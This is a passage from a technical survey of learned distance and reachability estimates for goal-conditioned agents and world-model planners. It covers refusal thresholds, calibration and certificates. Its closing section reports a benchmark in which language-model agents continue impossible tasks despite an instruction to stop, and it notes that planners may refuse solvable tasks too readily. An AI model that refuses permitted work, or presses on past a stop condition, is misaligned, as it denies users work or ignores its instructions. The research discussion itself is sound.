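The averages count only the groups that break the rule. Violations of nearly 600 steps are rare, and they occur in the two methods that derive distances from discounted values. Converting these values to distances exaggerates errors at long range, as the earlier table showed. Clipping the values also caps the distance, at about 1,146 steps for a discount of 0.99. If the direct distance is at the cap and the two legs through the third state add up to 560 steps, the excess is 586. The check doesn't show whether the direct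 distance is too long or one of the legs is too short, and only a leg that is too short is a false shortcut. Violations are more common among nearby states, but they are only one to three steps.

Opryshko and colleagues use this pattern in test-time graph search, a method for improving agents that others have already trained. They link 4,000 recorded states and search for a short route. Links with an estimated length $x$ below a limit $\tau$ keep that length, and the rest are given a length of $x \cdot 1000^{x/\tau}$. With $\tau$ at 24 steps, a link of 20 steps counts as 20 and a link of 24 counts as 24,000, so the search uses a long link only when there is nothing better. Removing long links altogether worked worse, because errors in the estimates then often left no path from the agent to the goal. The penalty doesn't affect a false link whose estimated length is one step, but success kept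 rising as they added states, up to 8,000, so such links were probably rare in these mazes.

The search raised HIQL's success from 0% to 81% for a moving point in a giant maze with short recordings, and from 4% to 78% for a humanoid robot. Most of the gain comes from breaking a long trip into short hops between recorded states, and the learned distances only have to be good enough to pick the hops. With straight-line distances between body positions in place of the learned ones, which ignores walls, success was 83% for the point and 73% for the humanoid. For a four-legged robot it was 60%, against 79% with learned distances.

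The right limit also depends on the agent. With HIQL, increasing $\tau$ from 12 to 48 steps cut success from 79% to 1% on the four-legged robot but raised it from 52% to 77% on the humanoid, perhaps because the humanoid covers less ground per step. These figures don't isolate errors in the learned distances, because a long hop can also fail when the distance is right but the policy can't cover it.

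Distant goals also make it hard to choose actions. In the earlier example with the goal 5 steps away, a move that wasted two steps lowered the arrival value by 0.019. With the goal 500 steps away, the same mistake lowers it by only 0.00013. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) shows that training on distant goals can even make a policy worse at reaching nearby ones. The experiments gave policies ideal intermediate goals at a fixed distance, so only the training differed. Policies that imitated recordings got much worse as their training goals moved further away, while policies that also learned from values declined less.

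The length of the longest hop in a planned route indicates how well the recordings support the route, and the agent can compute it without moving. Opryshko and colleagues divide this length by the estimated direct distance from start to goal. The ratio was between 0.04 and 0.22 in the mazes. It was between 0.46 and 0.62 in robot-arm tasks, where few recorded states lay between start and goal and the search raised the success rate by at most 2 percentage points. For an agent in C with goal A, every route must include a hop from C or D up to A or B, so the ratio should be close to 1. It should also be close to 1 for F, where a route exists but wasn't recorded. A low ratio doesn't guarantee success. GCIQL with the humanoid had a ratio of 0.11 in one giant maze but failed almost every time, because its policy was unreliable even over short distances.

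QRL has no triangle inequality violations in the table because its network can't produce them, whatever it learns. Obeying the inequality makes distances consistent with one another, but they can still be wrong. For example, a network that puts every pair of states 0 steps apart also obeys it.

Suppose a quasimetric network is correct all along the 100-step corridor, except that it puts positions 10 and 90 one step apart in both directions. By the triangle inequality, no distance can be longer than the route through that link, so the network must also shorten the distance for about a third of all pairs of positions. In an ordinary network, the same error could stay confined to one pair until a search for short paths used the false link. A quasimetric network's distances already include the shortcuts that such a search would find.

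The spread gives training many chances to remove the false link, because QRL pushes random pairs of states apart and a third of the pairs in the corridor would push against that link. But this pressure can't remove a link that the recordings contain, such as a single lucky crossing of the dangerous plank.

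## Learned distances in planners that match a goal image

The latent planner from the first section predicts where each action sequence ends and picks the one whose end is closest, in latent space, to the encoded goal image. That distance was not trained to estimate the number of steps to the goal. In 2026 several groups replaced or corrected it with costs learned from the recordings, mainly to choose better actions for goals the agent can reach. These new costs would differ widely from one another for room A or picture P.

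### What latent distance measures

Latent distance is the same in both directions. Rooms A and C are two steps apart in the recordings, so an encoder trained to predict the next state will probably place them fairly close together. The latent distance from C to the goal A is then small, although the drop makes A unreachable from C. An agent in D with the same goal would probably walk to C, because C is closer to A in latent space than D is, and stop below the ledge.

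The distance also doesn't depend on the step budget, so a goal has the same cost whether the agent has 5 steps left or 500. Picture P gets a finite cost too, and, as the first section explained, some action sequence always has the lowest cost.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that two world models can both predict perfectly and still differ in which of two goals is closer. Suppose goals A and D are each one unit from state C, D along the first latent axis and A along the second. Stretching the first axis tenfold puts D ten times as far away as A, and stretching the second instead puts A ten times as far away as D. Neither change reduces accuracy, because the world model can undo the stretch, make its old prediction and stretch the result again.

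The proof covers world models trained on prediction alone. Maes and colleagues also train LeWorldModel with a penalty that gives the latent states roughly the same spread in every direction, which rules out stretching a single axis. But the penalty can also make distant goals hard to tell apart. If the latent states follow a standard bell curve along each of 192 axes, two unrelated states are on average a squared distance of 2 × 192 = 384 apart. States a few steps apart are closer because they resemble each other. Once the resemblance has faded, the squared distance that the planner minimizes stays near 384 on average, however much further away the goal is. It is about the same for an unreachable room that looks nothing like the present one.

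In *Time-to-Goal*, Yu and Ye (2026) measured this flattening in two simulated mazes. They took pairs of states five actions apart in the same run and checked whether the state closer to a later goal had the lower cost. For goals 90 to 110 actions away, latent distance ordered the pairs correctly 53% of the time for a four-legged robot and 50% of the time in a four-room maze, compared with 50% for random guessing.

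### A cost that only ranks

Yu and Ye leave the encoder and the world model unchanged and train a small extra network $f$ on top. The new cost is a straight-line distance between its outputs, multiplied by a learned scale $\alpha$:

$$d(z_a, z_b) = \alpha\,\lVert f(z_a) - f(z_b) \rVert$$

Each training example consists of three states from one recording: a starting state, a near state $k$ steps later and a far state another $\Delta$ steps after that. The loss is

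$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + d(z_t, z_{t+k}) - d(z_t, z_{t+k+\Delta})\right)$$

It is zero when the far state is at least 1 unit further from the start than the near state. For example, in the recording A, B, C, D, it is zero for B and D if D is at least 1 unit further from A than B is.

This improved planning, raising average success over four tasks from 32.7% to 63.0%. Success rose from 18.0% to 58.7% for the robot in the maze and from 32.0% to 63.3% on a task with a cube. For goals 90 to 110 actions away, the new cost ordered the two states correctly 68% of the time for the robot and 62% in the four-room maze. A planner with a three-level hierarchy of world models still did better in both mazes (73.3% and 96.0%), but it needed about 120 times as many extra parameters.

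However, training doesn't fix the scale of the learned distance. The far state is always at least two steps later than the near one, so a distance that grows by 0.5 per step satisfies every comparison, and so does one that grows by 10 per step. An output of 40 could mean 80 steps or 4. Someone could work out the scale from the recordings, but they still couldn't set a cut-off for impossible goals, because no training example contains a pair of states without a route between them.

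The symmetry is a more serious problem. The cost from D to A equals the cost from A to D, which training keeps at about the cost of three steps. Time-to-Goal is therefore trained to predict that a goal on the wrong side of a one-way drop is near, and better training only increases the network's confidence in that prediction.

### Directed step counts

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, use a metric residual network, the directed design from the section on quasimetrics, and train it on actual step counts. Their loss has two parts:

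$$\mathbb{E}_{i<j}\left[\rho\left(d(z_i,z_j)-(j-i)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; m - d(z_i,z')\right)\right]$$

The first part moves the distance between two states of one recording towards the number of steps between them, using an error measure $\rho$ that limits the influence of large errors. In the second part, $z'$ is a state from another recording, and training increases its distance until it reaches a margin $m$.

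For an agent in C with goal A, only the second part applies, so the distance grows to $m$ and then stops. That improves on a symmetric cost, but $m$ is not reserved for unreachable goals, and a reachable room 30 steps away may get a similar output. The training windows are eight frames long, so the longest gap in training is 7 steps, and Bai and Xiong set $m$ in proportion to that. As in contrastive learning, training also pushes apart some states that are neighbours. Bai and Xiong acknowledge these false negatives and treat the output as a ranking whose scale need not match the true number of steps.

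They also found that a better ranking doesn't always give a better plan. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the learned distance ordered pairs of recorded states by time much better than latent distance did (rank correlation 0.91 against 0.79). But the planner succeeded only 69% of the time with the learned distance and 86% with latent distance. Nearly all the extra failures happened after the agent had touched the block, when success depends on small corrections to the block's position and angle.

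Bai and Xiong therefore plan with the learned distance only in a two-room maze and on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm. On Push-T and the cube task they return to planning with latent distance, computed with the encoder that the new training has changed, so even a perfect estimate for an impossible goal would not change what the agent does on those two tasks.

Sommer and Schilling's cost comes closer to marking a goal as impossible. They train a directed network to estimate the discounted number of steps to the goal, and they include goals from other recordings in training. This number is the step penalty from the section on discounting with the sign reversed. At their discount of 0.98, the exact value is 50 for an impossible goal such as A and 19.8 for a goal 25 steps away. In theory, a cut-off of 35 would therefore separate A from every goal in their 25-step tests. For tests with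 goals 100 steps away, they use a discount of 0.99, which gives exact values of 100 for an impossible goal and 63.4 for a goal 100 steps away.

It is less certain that the trained network's estimate gets near 50 for an impossible goal. To favour the shortest recorded route, the loss penalises an estimate that is too high about 32 times as heavily as one that is too low. The estimate for an impossible goal has to rise to the ceiling, but the loss pushes it up only weakly. Sommer and Schilling also chose among saved versions of the network by success on reachable goals. In three of the ten combinations of task, world model and goal distance, they picked the first version, saved after 3,000 of a possible 18,000 training steps.

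Replacing latent distance with this cost, while keeping the same world model and the same search, gave mixed results:

| Success rate (%) with LeWorldModel | Latent distance | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 25 steps away | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | 13.3 | 73.0 |
| Two-jointed arm, loose tolerance | 98.7 | 88.0 |
| Two-jointed arm, tight tolerance | 80.3 | 63.3 |
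| Cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0 | 77.7 |

The learned cost helped most where a wall separates places that look close together, but it hurt performance on the arm task, where latent distance was already a good guide. The paper's main contribution is a network that improves a plan in eight rounds, using only the cost of the imagined end and the direction in which changing the actions would lower it. It reached 99.3% on the 100-step two-room task with 9 imagined rollouts per decision instead of 9,000. This planner also returns a plan for every goal. When every imagined end has a cost of 50, the cost gives no direction for improving the plan, and the agent still carries out the plan from the eighth round.

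A learned cost also depends on the world model that predicts the final state. In the cube task, Sommer and Schilling found that LeWorldModel sometimes predicted a successful pickup when the grasp had missed the cube. The cost of that predicted state is low and may even be exact, but the robot can't reach it with those actions. Adding the planner's attempts to the training data and retraining the world model raised success from 92.7% to 95.0%, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with a second world model.

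### Asking whether the goal is within reach

Li and colleagues' method, RC-aux, adds a small classifier $R(z, z', h)$ to LeWorldModel to estimate whether the agent can get from $z$ to $z'$ within $h$ steps. It also trains the world model to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, because the planner uses the model that way.

If $z'$ comes $\Delta$ steps after $z$ in a recording, the pair's label is 1 when the budget $h$ is at least $\Delta$ and 0 otherwise. In the recording A, B, C, D, the pair (A, D) has label 0 for budgets of 0, 1 and 2, and label 1 for budgets of 3 or more. A pair of states from different recordings has label 0 at every budget.

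Li and colleagues call the examples with too small a budget *temporal hard negatives*, and they prove that the classifier needs them. Without them, every pair from one recording would have label 1 and every mixed pair label 0, so a network could ignore $h$ and fit all the labels by recognising whether two pictures come from the same recording. With hard negatives, the same pair has different labels at budgets of 2 and 3, so a network must use $h$ to fit the labels.

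The planner applies the classifier to states predicted by the world model, so some training pairs start from a predicted state instead of a camera image. Without these pairs, the classifier might be reliable on real images but unreliable during planning.

A perfectly trained classifier outputs the share of positive labels for its input, which can differ from the chance of reaching the goal. Suppose half the recordings take 3 steps from A to D and half take 9. For a budget of 3, the classifier should output 0.5, although D can always be reached from A in 3 steps. Pairs that mix recordings lower the output further, because a D from another recording is labeled out of reach even from C.

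Li and colleagues describe what they learn as reachability supported by the dataset, and bound how far it can be from the truth. If the recorded agent never took more than $c$ times the shortest route, a goal it didn't reach within $h$ steps is more than $h/c$ steps away. This bound applies only to pairs that the recordings connect, so it doesn't cover C and A, or C and F, which have no recorded gap to compare with the shortest route.

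The training objectives aim at the following outputs for the two trips between A and C:

| Cost or score | A to C, two steps | C to A, impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | some number | the same number |
| Time-to-Goal | some number | the same number |
| Temporal-Distance-JEPA | 2 | at least the margin $m$ |
| Learned cost-to-go, discount 0.98 | 1.98 | 50 |
| RC-aux score, budget of 4 | well above 0 | 0 |

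The last two rows look promising for A. For E, F and P, all the learned outputs are guesses, for the reason given in the argument about the two buildings.

### How the planner uses the score

RC-aux still uses latent distance as its basic cost. For an action sequence that covers $H$ steps, the planner asks at each imagined state along the way whether the goal is within reach in the remaining steps, and it keeps the highest answer:

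$$R = \max_{1 \le k < H} R\left(\hat z_{t+k},\, z_g,\, H-k\right)$$

It then reduces the cost of sequences with a high score:

$$C_{\text{RC}} = C_{\text{base}} \cdot \max\left(m,\; 1 - \lambda R\right)$$

Here, $C_{\text{base}}$ is the squared latent distance, $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $m$ is now a small positive number that keeps the cost from becoming zero.

With a weight of 0.35, a planner might compare two sequences. One ends on the wrong side of a wall, at a latent distance of 100, and has a score of 0. The other ends on the way to the door, at a latent distance of 140, and has a score of 0.9. The first sequence's cost stays at 100, while the second's falls to 140 × (1 − 0.35 × 0.9) = 95.9, so the planner takes the route through the door.

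If the goal is impossible, a correct classifier doesn't change the planner's choice, even though this is when its answer matters most. Every sequence gets a score of 0, so each factor is 1, the costs are 100 and 140 again, and the planner picks the first sequence, as it would without the classifier. Li and colleagues state that a low score adds no penalty and only removes the discount. Raising $\lambda$ makes no difference, because it is multiplied by 0.

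A score of 0 also wouldn't prove that a goal is impossible, because distant goals get the same score when the budget is short. With $H = 5$, the planner never uses a budget of more than 4 world-model steps, or about 20 actions.

Scores that are too high are more likely to affect the plan than scores that are too low. In the two-room task, the planner uses 36,000 scores per decision, from 30 rounds of 300 sequences with four scores each. It takes the highest score in each sequence and then picks the lowest-cost sequence, which favours scores that are too high by accident. When the goal is impossible, only such an error could make the classifier change the plan.

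### Results for RC-aux

Li and colleagues compared RC-aux with a LeWorldModel trained for the same extra time. Each number is an average over 250 attempts. The last two columns compare RC-aux with the original LeWorldModel on the same 250 attempts.

| Task | Weight $\lambda$ | LeWorldModel, extra training (%) | RC-aux (%) | Solved only by RC-aux | Solved only by LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
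| Wall | 0.85 | 52.8 | 83.6 | 85 | 2 |
| TwoRoom | 0.35 | 88.8 | 98.0 | 24 | 1 |
| Reacher | 0.35 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 32 | 17 |
| Cube | 0 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 15 | 6 |
| Push-T | 0.35 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 14 | 13 |

RC-aux gives a large gain in Wall, where an obstacle blocks the direct path, but it did not help on Push-T. DINO-WM, an earlier planner, has a published result of 96% on Wall, but its image encoder makes it more than twice as large.

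The planner gives the score a weight of 0 in the cube task, so the gain there comes from how training reshaped the latent space. On Reacher, the gain came from the score. RC-aux succeeded 81.2% of the time with the score switched off, no better than LeWorldModel, and the score added 6 points. On Wall, training alone raised success to 74.8%, and the planner's use of the score accounts for the rest of the gain.

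Li and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question about a budget with a directed distance trained to match the gap, and left everything else the same. Without the score in the planner, training on the yes-or-no question gave 93.2% on TwoRoom and 74.8% on Wall, while training on the distance gave 87.6% and 63.6%. On Wall, the distance did worse than multi-step prediction with no reachability training, which reached 69.6%.

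Bai and Xiong retested RC-aux without using its score in the planner and got a different pattern. It raised success on the cube task from 68.0% to 81.6%, a much larger gain than Li and colleagues found. It gained 1.2 points on TwoRoom and scored 2.2 points below LeWorldModel on Push-T. Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. LeWorldModel with latent distance scored 88.8% on TwoRoom in one paper, 97.4% in another and 84.0% in a third. A gain of a few points in any of these papers is therefore weak evidence that one cost function is better than another.

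### Tests without impossible goals

None of these four papers tested an unreachable goal. Sommer and Schilling took each goal from 25 or 100 steps later in a held-out recording. Yu and Ye used pairs of frames from expert recordings, 75 actions apart in two of their tasks, and in the robot maze they used trips that an expert had completed. Bai and Xiong set their goals 25 steps after the start. Li and colleagues did the same in four of their five tasks and describe no unreachable goals in the fifth, Wall.

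Some test goals required almost no action. Sommer and Schilling ran the cube task with a robot that did nothing, and it succeeded in 56.0% of the 25-step tests and 45.3% of the 100-step tests. A planner that scores 74% on the 25-step tests has therefore closed only about two fifths of the gap between doing nothing and perfect success. Yu and Ye's version of the cube task centres each test on a grasp, which may be why plain latent distance scored only 32% there.

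Low prediction error does not replace such tests. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, took a small four-room grid and added moving cells that the agent's actions did not affect. With 30 such cells, the predictions for different actions became almost identical. The average distance between them fell from about 1.28 to 0.002, while the prediction error on held-out data kept falling. A standard world model then reached its goal 57% of the time, and one that predicted the effect of the action separately from everything else reached it 92 to 93% of the time.

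In a model like the standard one, every action sequence leads to nearly the same predicted state, so all sequences get nearly the same cost, whichever distance the planner uses. The costs are also nearly equal when the goal is impossible and the learned cost is at its maximum everywhere. Nearly equal costs can therefore mean either that no action helps or that the world model's predictions no longer depend on the actions.

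Prediction error can't show that a goal state is missing from the training data either, because researchers usually measure it on held-out recordings from the same collection. In the building, the training and held-out recordings all stay in rooms A to D. The world model could predict every recording perfectly, and the learned cost could match every recorded gap, without either network having seen room F or the corridor that leads to it.

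## Refusing a goal before acting

The planners in the previous section attempt every goal. An agent that can decline a goal needs a *refusal threshold*, a cut-off on its estimate of whether the goal can be reached, beyond which it doesn't start. Wherever the threshold is set, the agent will sometimes refuse a goal it could have reached and sometimes attempt an impossible one.

### False alarms and the cost of failure

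Suppose a user sets 1,000 goals, of which 50 are impossible. The agent's test flags 90% of the impossible goals and 10% of the reachable ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Reachable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flags, 45 (32%) are right. Reachable goals outnumber impossible ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce most of the flags. For more than half the flags to be right, the test would have to flag fewer than 4.7% of the reachable goals. If half the goals were impossible, 90% of the same test's flags would be right.

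The share of impossible goals depends on who sets them. A user who knows the building will rarely ask for a sealed room. The generator in Zhao and colleagues' sword-and-shield game proposed impossible targets about 8% of the time, and at that rate 44% of the goals flagged as impossible would actually be impossible.

Whether 45 avoided failures are worth 95 lost goals depends on what each error costs. Let $c_a$ be the cost of attempting an impossible goal, $c_r$ the cost of refusing a reachable one, and $p$ the probability that this goal is impossible, given its score. Refusing is cheaper on average when $p\,c_a > (1-p)\,c_r$, which means

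$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_r + c_a}$$

If a failed attempt is as bad as a lost goal, the agent should refuse when $p$ is above 50%. If a failed attempt is nine times as bad, the agent should refuse when $p$ is above 10%. A flagged goal in the example has a $p$ of 32%, so the agent should refuse it if a failed attempt is more than 2.1 times as bad as a lost goal.

The next table applies three invented cut-offs to the same 1,000 goals. The cost of one wrongly refused goal is 1.

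| Cut-off | Impossible goals attempted | Reachable goals refused | Total cost if a failed attempt costs 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Flags 60% of impossible and 2% of reachable goals | 20 | 19 | 39 | 219 | 2,019 |
| Flags 90% and 10% | 5 | 95 | 100 | 145 | 595 |
| Flags 98% and 40% | 1 | 380 | 381 | 390 | 480 |

The cut-off that minimizes expected loss flags more goals as the consequences of failure get worse. A robot should rarely refuse if a failed attempt only wastes a minute, but often if it might jump off a ledge it can't climb back up. If the agent can ask the user to confirm a flagged goal, a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary question, so the agent can flag more goals.

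The formula requires a real probability, and a learned value or distance is not one. The errors in such an estimate are also concentrated on particular goals. With the step penalty and a discount of 0.99, a cut-off at −99 refuses every goal more than 458 steps away, so it acts as a distance limit. A cut-off at −99.9 extends the limit to 687 steps, but it works only if the network's error is well below 0.1 on a scale of 100.

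### One test for familiarity, another for reachability

An estimate learned from recordings carries information only about goals that resemble the recordings. The agent therefore needs a familiarity test, which checks whether the goal resembles the training data, as well as a reachability test. For the agent in C, the best that both can do is this:

| Goal | Familiarity test | Reachability estimate | Sensible response |
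|---|---|---|---|
| D | familiar | one step | attempt |
| A | familiar | no recorded route | refuse |
| F | unfamiliar | a guess | treat as unknown |
| E | unfamiliar | a guess | treat as unknown |
| P | unfamiliar, unless it looks like a recorded room | a guess | treat as unknown |

A familiarity test alone would accept A. A reachability estimate alone would accept E or P whenever the network happened to output a low distance. Using both gives the right answer for A and D and labels F, E and P "unknown", because the recordings can't distinguish them. The agent makes a mistake only if it treats "unknown" as "impossible", which rules out F. For an unknown goal, it can ask the user or, if the risk is acceptable, explore.

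The familiarity test can still accept P if it looks enough like a recorded room. The agent then depends on a reachability estimator that may never have been trained on such a picture. Zhao and colleagues' feasibility evaluator is partly protected against this because its training includes invented targets.

Testing the familiarity of the whole trip, from start to goal, would flag the trip from C to A, which no recording contains. But it would also flag the trip from A to D if one recording covered A to B and another covered B to D, even though combining recordings is the main strength of learned distances.

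Two tests also produce more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 10% of reachable goals and their errors are independent, together they flag 19%.

### Measuring familiarity

A *distance score* measures how far the encoded goal is from the nearest recorded state. To choose the cut-off, a designer can set some recordings aside and find the distance that 95% of their states fall below. This cut-off wrongly flags about 5% of new goals that resemble the recordings.

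A *density score* is a goal's probability density under a distribution fitted to the recorded states, and the test flags goals with low density. This can fail when the vectors have many dimensions. If the latent states follow a standard normal distribution along each of 192 axes, their squared lengths average 192 and rarely fall below 130. But the density is highest at the zero vector, far from any recorded state, so a nonsense picture that the encoder placed near zero would get almost the best possible score. A careful test therefore also flags goals with a higher density than any recorded state.

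Both scores depend on the encoder. If the encoder discards the detail that makes P an impossible room, P and a real room get nearly the same vector, and no calculation on the vectors can separate them.

Eysenbach and colleagues used an *ensemble* of networks to guard against false shortcuts, but an ensemble can also test whether a goal is familiar. The training data push the networks towards the same answer on familiar goals but not on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement is a sign that a goal may be unfamiliar. If training included A as a goal for C and D, all the networks should agree that A is out of reach, so the ensemble would correctly treat A as familiar.

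Agreement between networks on an unfamiliar goal is weaker evidence, because networks with the same design may make similar errors, as Eysenbach and colleagues' networks did when they shared layers.

### Calibration against real attempts

Developers can turn a score into a probability by letting the agent attempt many goals and measuring how often it succeeds at each score. If it reaches 30 of 100 goals with about the same score, a similar goal has roughly a 30% chance of success, whatever the score was meant to measure.

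*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model agent in a text game to predict its own success at goals given as written instructions. A second copy of the model reads each goal, and a small added network outputs the probability that the agent will achieve it within a fixed number of steps. The outcomes of recent attempts serve as training data. Because the copy represents similar instructions in similar ways, the predictions extend to goals the agent has never tried.

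The prediction reflects the agent's present ability, so an impossible goal and a reachable one that the agent hasn't learned yet both get a value near 0. That does little harm in MAGELLAN, which mostly picks practice goals whose predicted success has recently changed. But a user deciding whether to give up on a goal would need to know whether it is impossible or just not learned yet.

Counts from a limited number of attempts are uncertain, and a statistical certificate puts a bound on that uncertainty. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare three ways to obtain one for estimates of the states that a system can reach. The simplest is the *holdout method*, which tests a finished estimate on fresh trials. Suppose a refusal test accepts 100 fresh goals and the agent fails on 2 of them. The bound is the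 largest failure rate at which 2 or fewer failures would still occur at least 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{100}{j} e^j (1-e)^{100-j} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.062$$

The certificate states that at most 6.2% of accepted goals will fail, and this statement is wrong for at most 5% of the possible sets of 100 trials.

With *conformal prediction*, the designer first chooses an acceptable error rate and then sets the cut-off to achieve it. Suppose the agent has reached 99 goals, and the designer accepts a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a reachable goal. The designer sorts the 99 estimated distances and sets the cut-off at the 90th smallest. The next reachable goal of the same kind then has at most a 10% chance of being refused, on average over possible sets of 99 goals. The true rate varies from set to set around 10%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

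The error rate has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Dietrich and colleagues write that an earlier paper broke this rule by setting the rate from the observed number of failures. A conformal bound that holds for every possible number of failures is weaker. For 2 failures in 100, it is about 11.5% instead of 6.2%.

The conformal cut-off limits only wrong refusals. Limiting attempts at impossible goals the same way would need a sample of goals known to be impossible, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that a goal is impossible. An agent can also get a certificate for its overall failure rate even if its test for refusing goals is useless. In the first example, an agent that attempts all 1,000 goals fails on only 50, so it could be certified to fail less than 7% of the time without refusing any.

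### Calibrating a learned reachable set

*Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a simulated drone race. One drone has to overtake another, without getting too close to it, and approach a gate within 30 steps. A network's learned value should be positive in every state from which the drone's policy succeeds. The researchers start the drone in selected states, let it fly, and check whether the value had the right sign.

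Deglurkar and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones that only move the cut-off on the learned value. If the network ranks states in the wrong order, no cut-off separates successes from failures. Their method instead uses the flights to update the set itself, choosing mostly states near its boundary, where errors are most likely. They use conformal prediction to check whether this choice finds the errors.

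They varied only two to four of the twelve numbers that describe a state. With two, the set is certified to misclassify at most about 10% of states, with roughly 90% confidence. With four, the bound rises to 21%. One of the simpler methods reached a bound of 0.3% with two numbers varied, but it used the most flights, and its certificate covers only states that are wrongly included because the drone fails from them. The new method's certificate also covers states that are wrongly excluded, and the method balanced the two kinds of error better.

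All the methods did worse on a group of states that were rare in the network's training. The certificates can still be correct there, because the researchers drew test states from that same group. A certificate for common states would not have revealed the worse performance.

A correct certificate can still leave out states the agent can reach. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set contains a new sample with the promised probability but may not be close to the full reachable set. For example, if the agent ends up in F on one trip in 200, a set that excludes F can still cover 99% of trips.

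### When the goals change

All three methods that Dietrich and colleagues compare assume that the trials are independent draws from one distribution and that new cases come from the same distribution. An out-of-distribution goal breaks this assumption by definition, so a hundred successful trips among rooms A to D don't justify any estimate of the success rate for reaching F, E or P.

The distribution can also change because the agent works well. Users who see it succeed may start to ask for more distant rooms.

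*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) describes a version of conformal prediction that corrects for changes in the mix of cases by weighting each calibration example. The designer has to know how much more common each kind of case has become. If distant rooms made up 10% of the calibration goals and now make up 30% of requests, their results count three times as much. This correction can't be applied to F, which made up 0% of the calibration goals and so has no results to weight.

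Another approach calibrates predictions one move at a time. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) bounds the uncertainty about the system's next state at each time step, then checks whether the system stays safe for every outcome within those bounds. This could help an agent whose goal is new if the moves that lead to it are familiar. It doesn't help with the corridor to F, because the recordings contain no move into it.

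### The argument against added uncertainty scores

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that the usual method for handling unfamiliar inputs can't work in general. That method is to train a network and then add an uncertainty score, such as an ensemble's disagreement or the distance to the training data. According to the paper, refusing to answer amounts to claiming that the data leave the answer open, and whether they do depends on which rules one assumes.

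In the building with the ladder, the recordings rule out a return from C to A only if we assume that every drop is one-way. The distance from A to its nearest recorded state is the same with or without that assumption, so we can't use it to determine whether the recordings rule out the return.

The paper's experiment uses the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$. The training data were 1,200 points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin, and the test points were at distances of 2.2 to 4. Because sine repeats, 56.3% of the test points fall at the same position in its cycle as points in the training range. A program that searched through formulas recovered the exact function and had an error of about $10^{-16}$ on these test points. An ensemble of six networks had an average error of 4.43 on them and 4.21 on the other test points, although the function stays between −1 and 1.

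Both uncertainty scores ranked the two groups in the wrong order. The points whose answers the data determined were further from the training data on average (1.16 against 0.82), and the networks disagreed more about them (0.78 against 0.57). A distance-based detector would therefore be more likely to flag these points than the ones the data left undetermined.

The ranking is weaker evidence against the scores than it looks, because the networks were wrong about both groups. A detector that rejected all the distant points would have been right not to trust the networks' predictions there. The experiment shows that a score can't identify what a better learner could have worked out, but an agent deciding whether to trust its own network has an easier question. The 56.3% also depends on using only the fact that the formula repeats, since the complete formula gives an answer for every point.

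A second experiment is stronger evidence against ensembles. The networks learned a function that falls with the square of the distance from the origin. At distances beyond the training data, their average error was 2.42, but their disagreement was only 9% of that. They all extended the function in nearly the same straight line, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

The proposed alternative, a system that commits to an exact rule, can also fail. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from the available operations, the search returned a wrong formula without a warning, and only its poor fit to the training data revealed the error. A list of the recorded moves in a building is an exact rule, and it correctly leaves F, E and P unknown, but nobody has a suitable list of operations to search through for a robot with a camera.

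Rocha and colleagues also acknowledge that a system that abstains whenever it lacks a fact will sometimes abstain when a network's guess would have been right. In the first table's terms, it has fewer failed attempts but more lost goals.

The argument shows that the agent in C can't use a familiarity score to tell F from E, as the example of two buildings with identical recordings had already shown. It doesn't rule out using the score to classify both as "unknown".

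### Refusal in language-driven agents

Agents built on language models usually judge whether they can do a task from its text, without using a learned distance. They make the same two errors, and researchers have mainly measured one of them.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible, using a method called FeasiGen. They ran three models on solvable tasks, found the software tools that every successful attempt had used, and removed those tools. Two people checked 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. In most of the clear mistakes, another tool could do the removed tool's job.

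Each agent had an instruction to judge first whether the task was feasible and to reply with a stop message if it wasn't. The share of impossible tasks that agents continued anyway, averaged over four sets of tasks, varied widely:

| Agent | Impossible tasks continued |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 plans, GPT-OSS-120B carries out the plan | 12.6% |
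| Qwen3.5-122B plans, GPT-OSS-120B carries out the plan | 2.6% |

Continuing used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as stopping early. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning helps because the planner has to list the tools it needs before using any.

The 2.6% may also mean that the planner refuses too readily. The paper doesn't separately report how often agents stop on solvable tasks, and it includes no runs of the planning pairs on solvable tasks. Its combined score for a pair uses the success rate of the second model working alone, so unnecessary refusals by the planner would not lower that score.

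The paper also reports that models completed many of the impossible tasks correctly, possibly from memory. For every model and task set, its count of these successes equals the number of tasks the model continued, so the counts don't show how many continued tasks succeeded.

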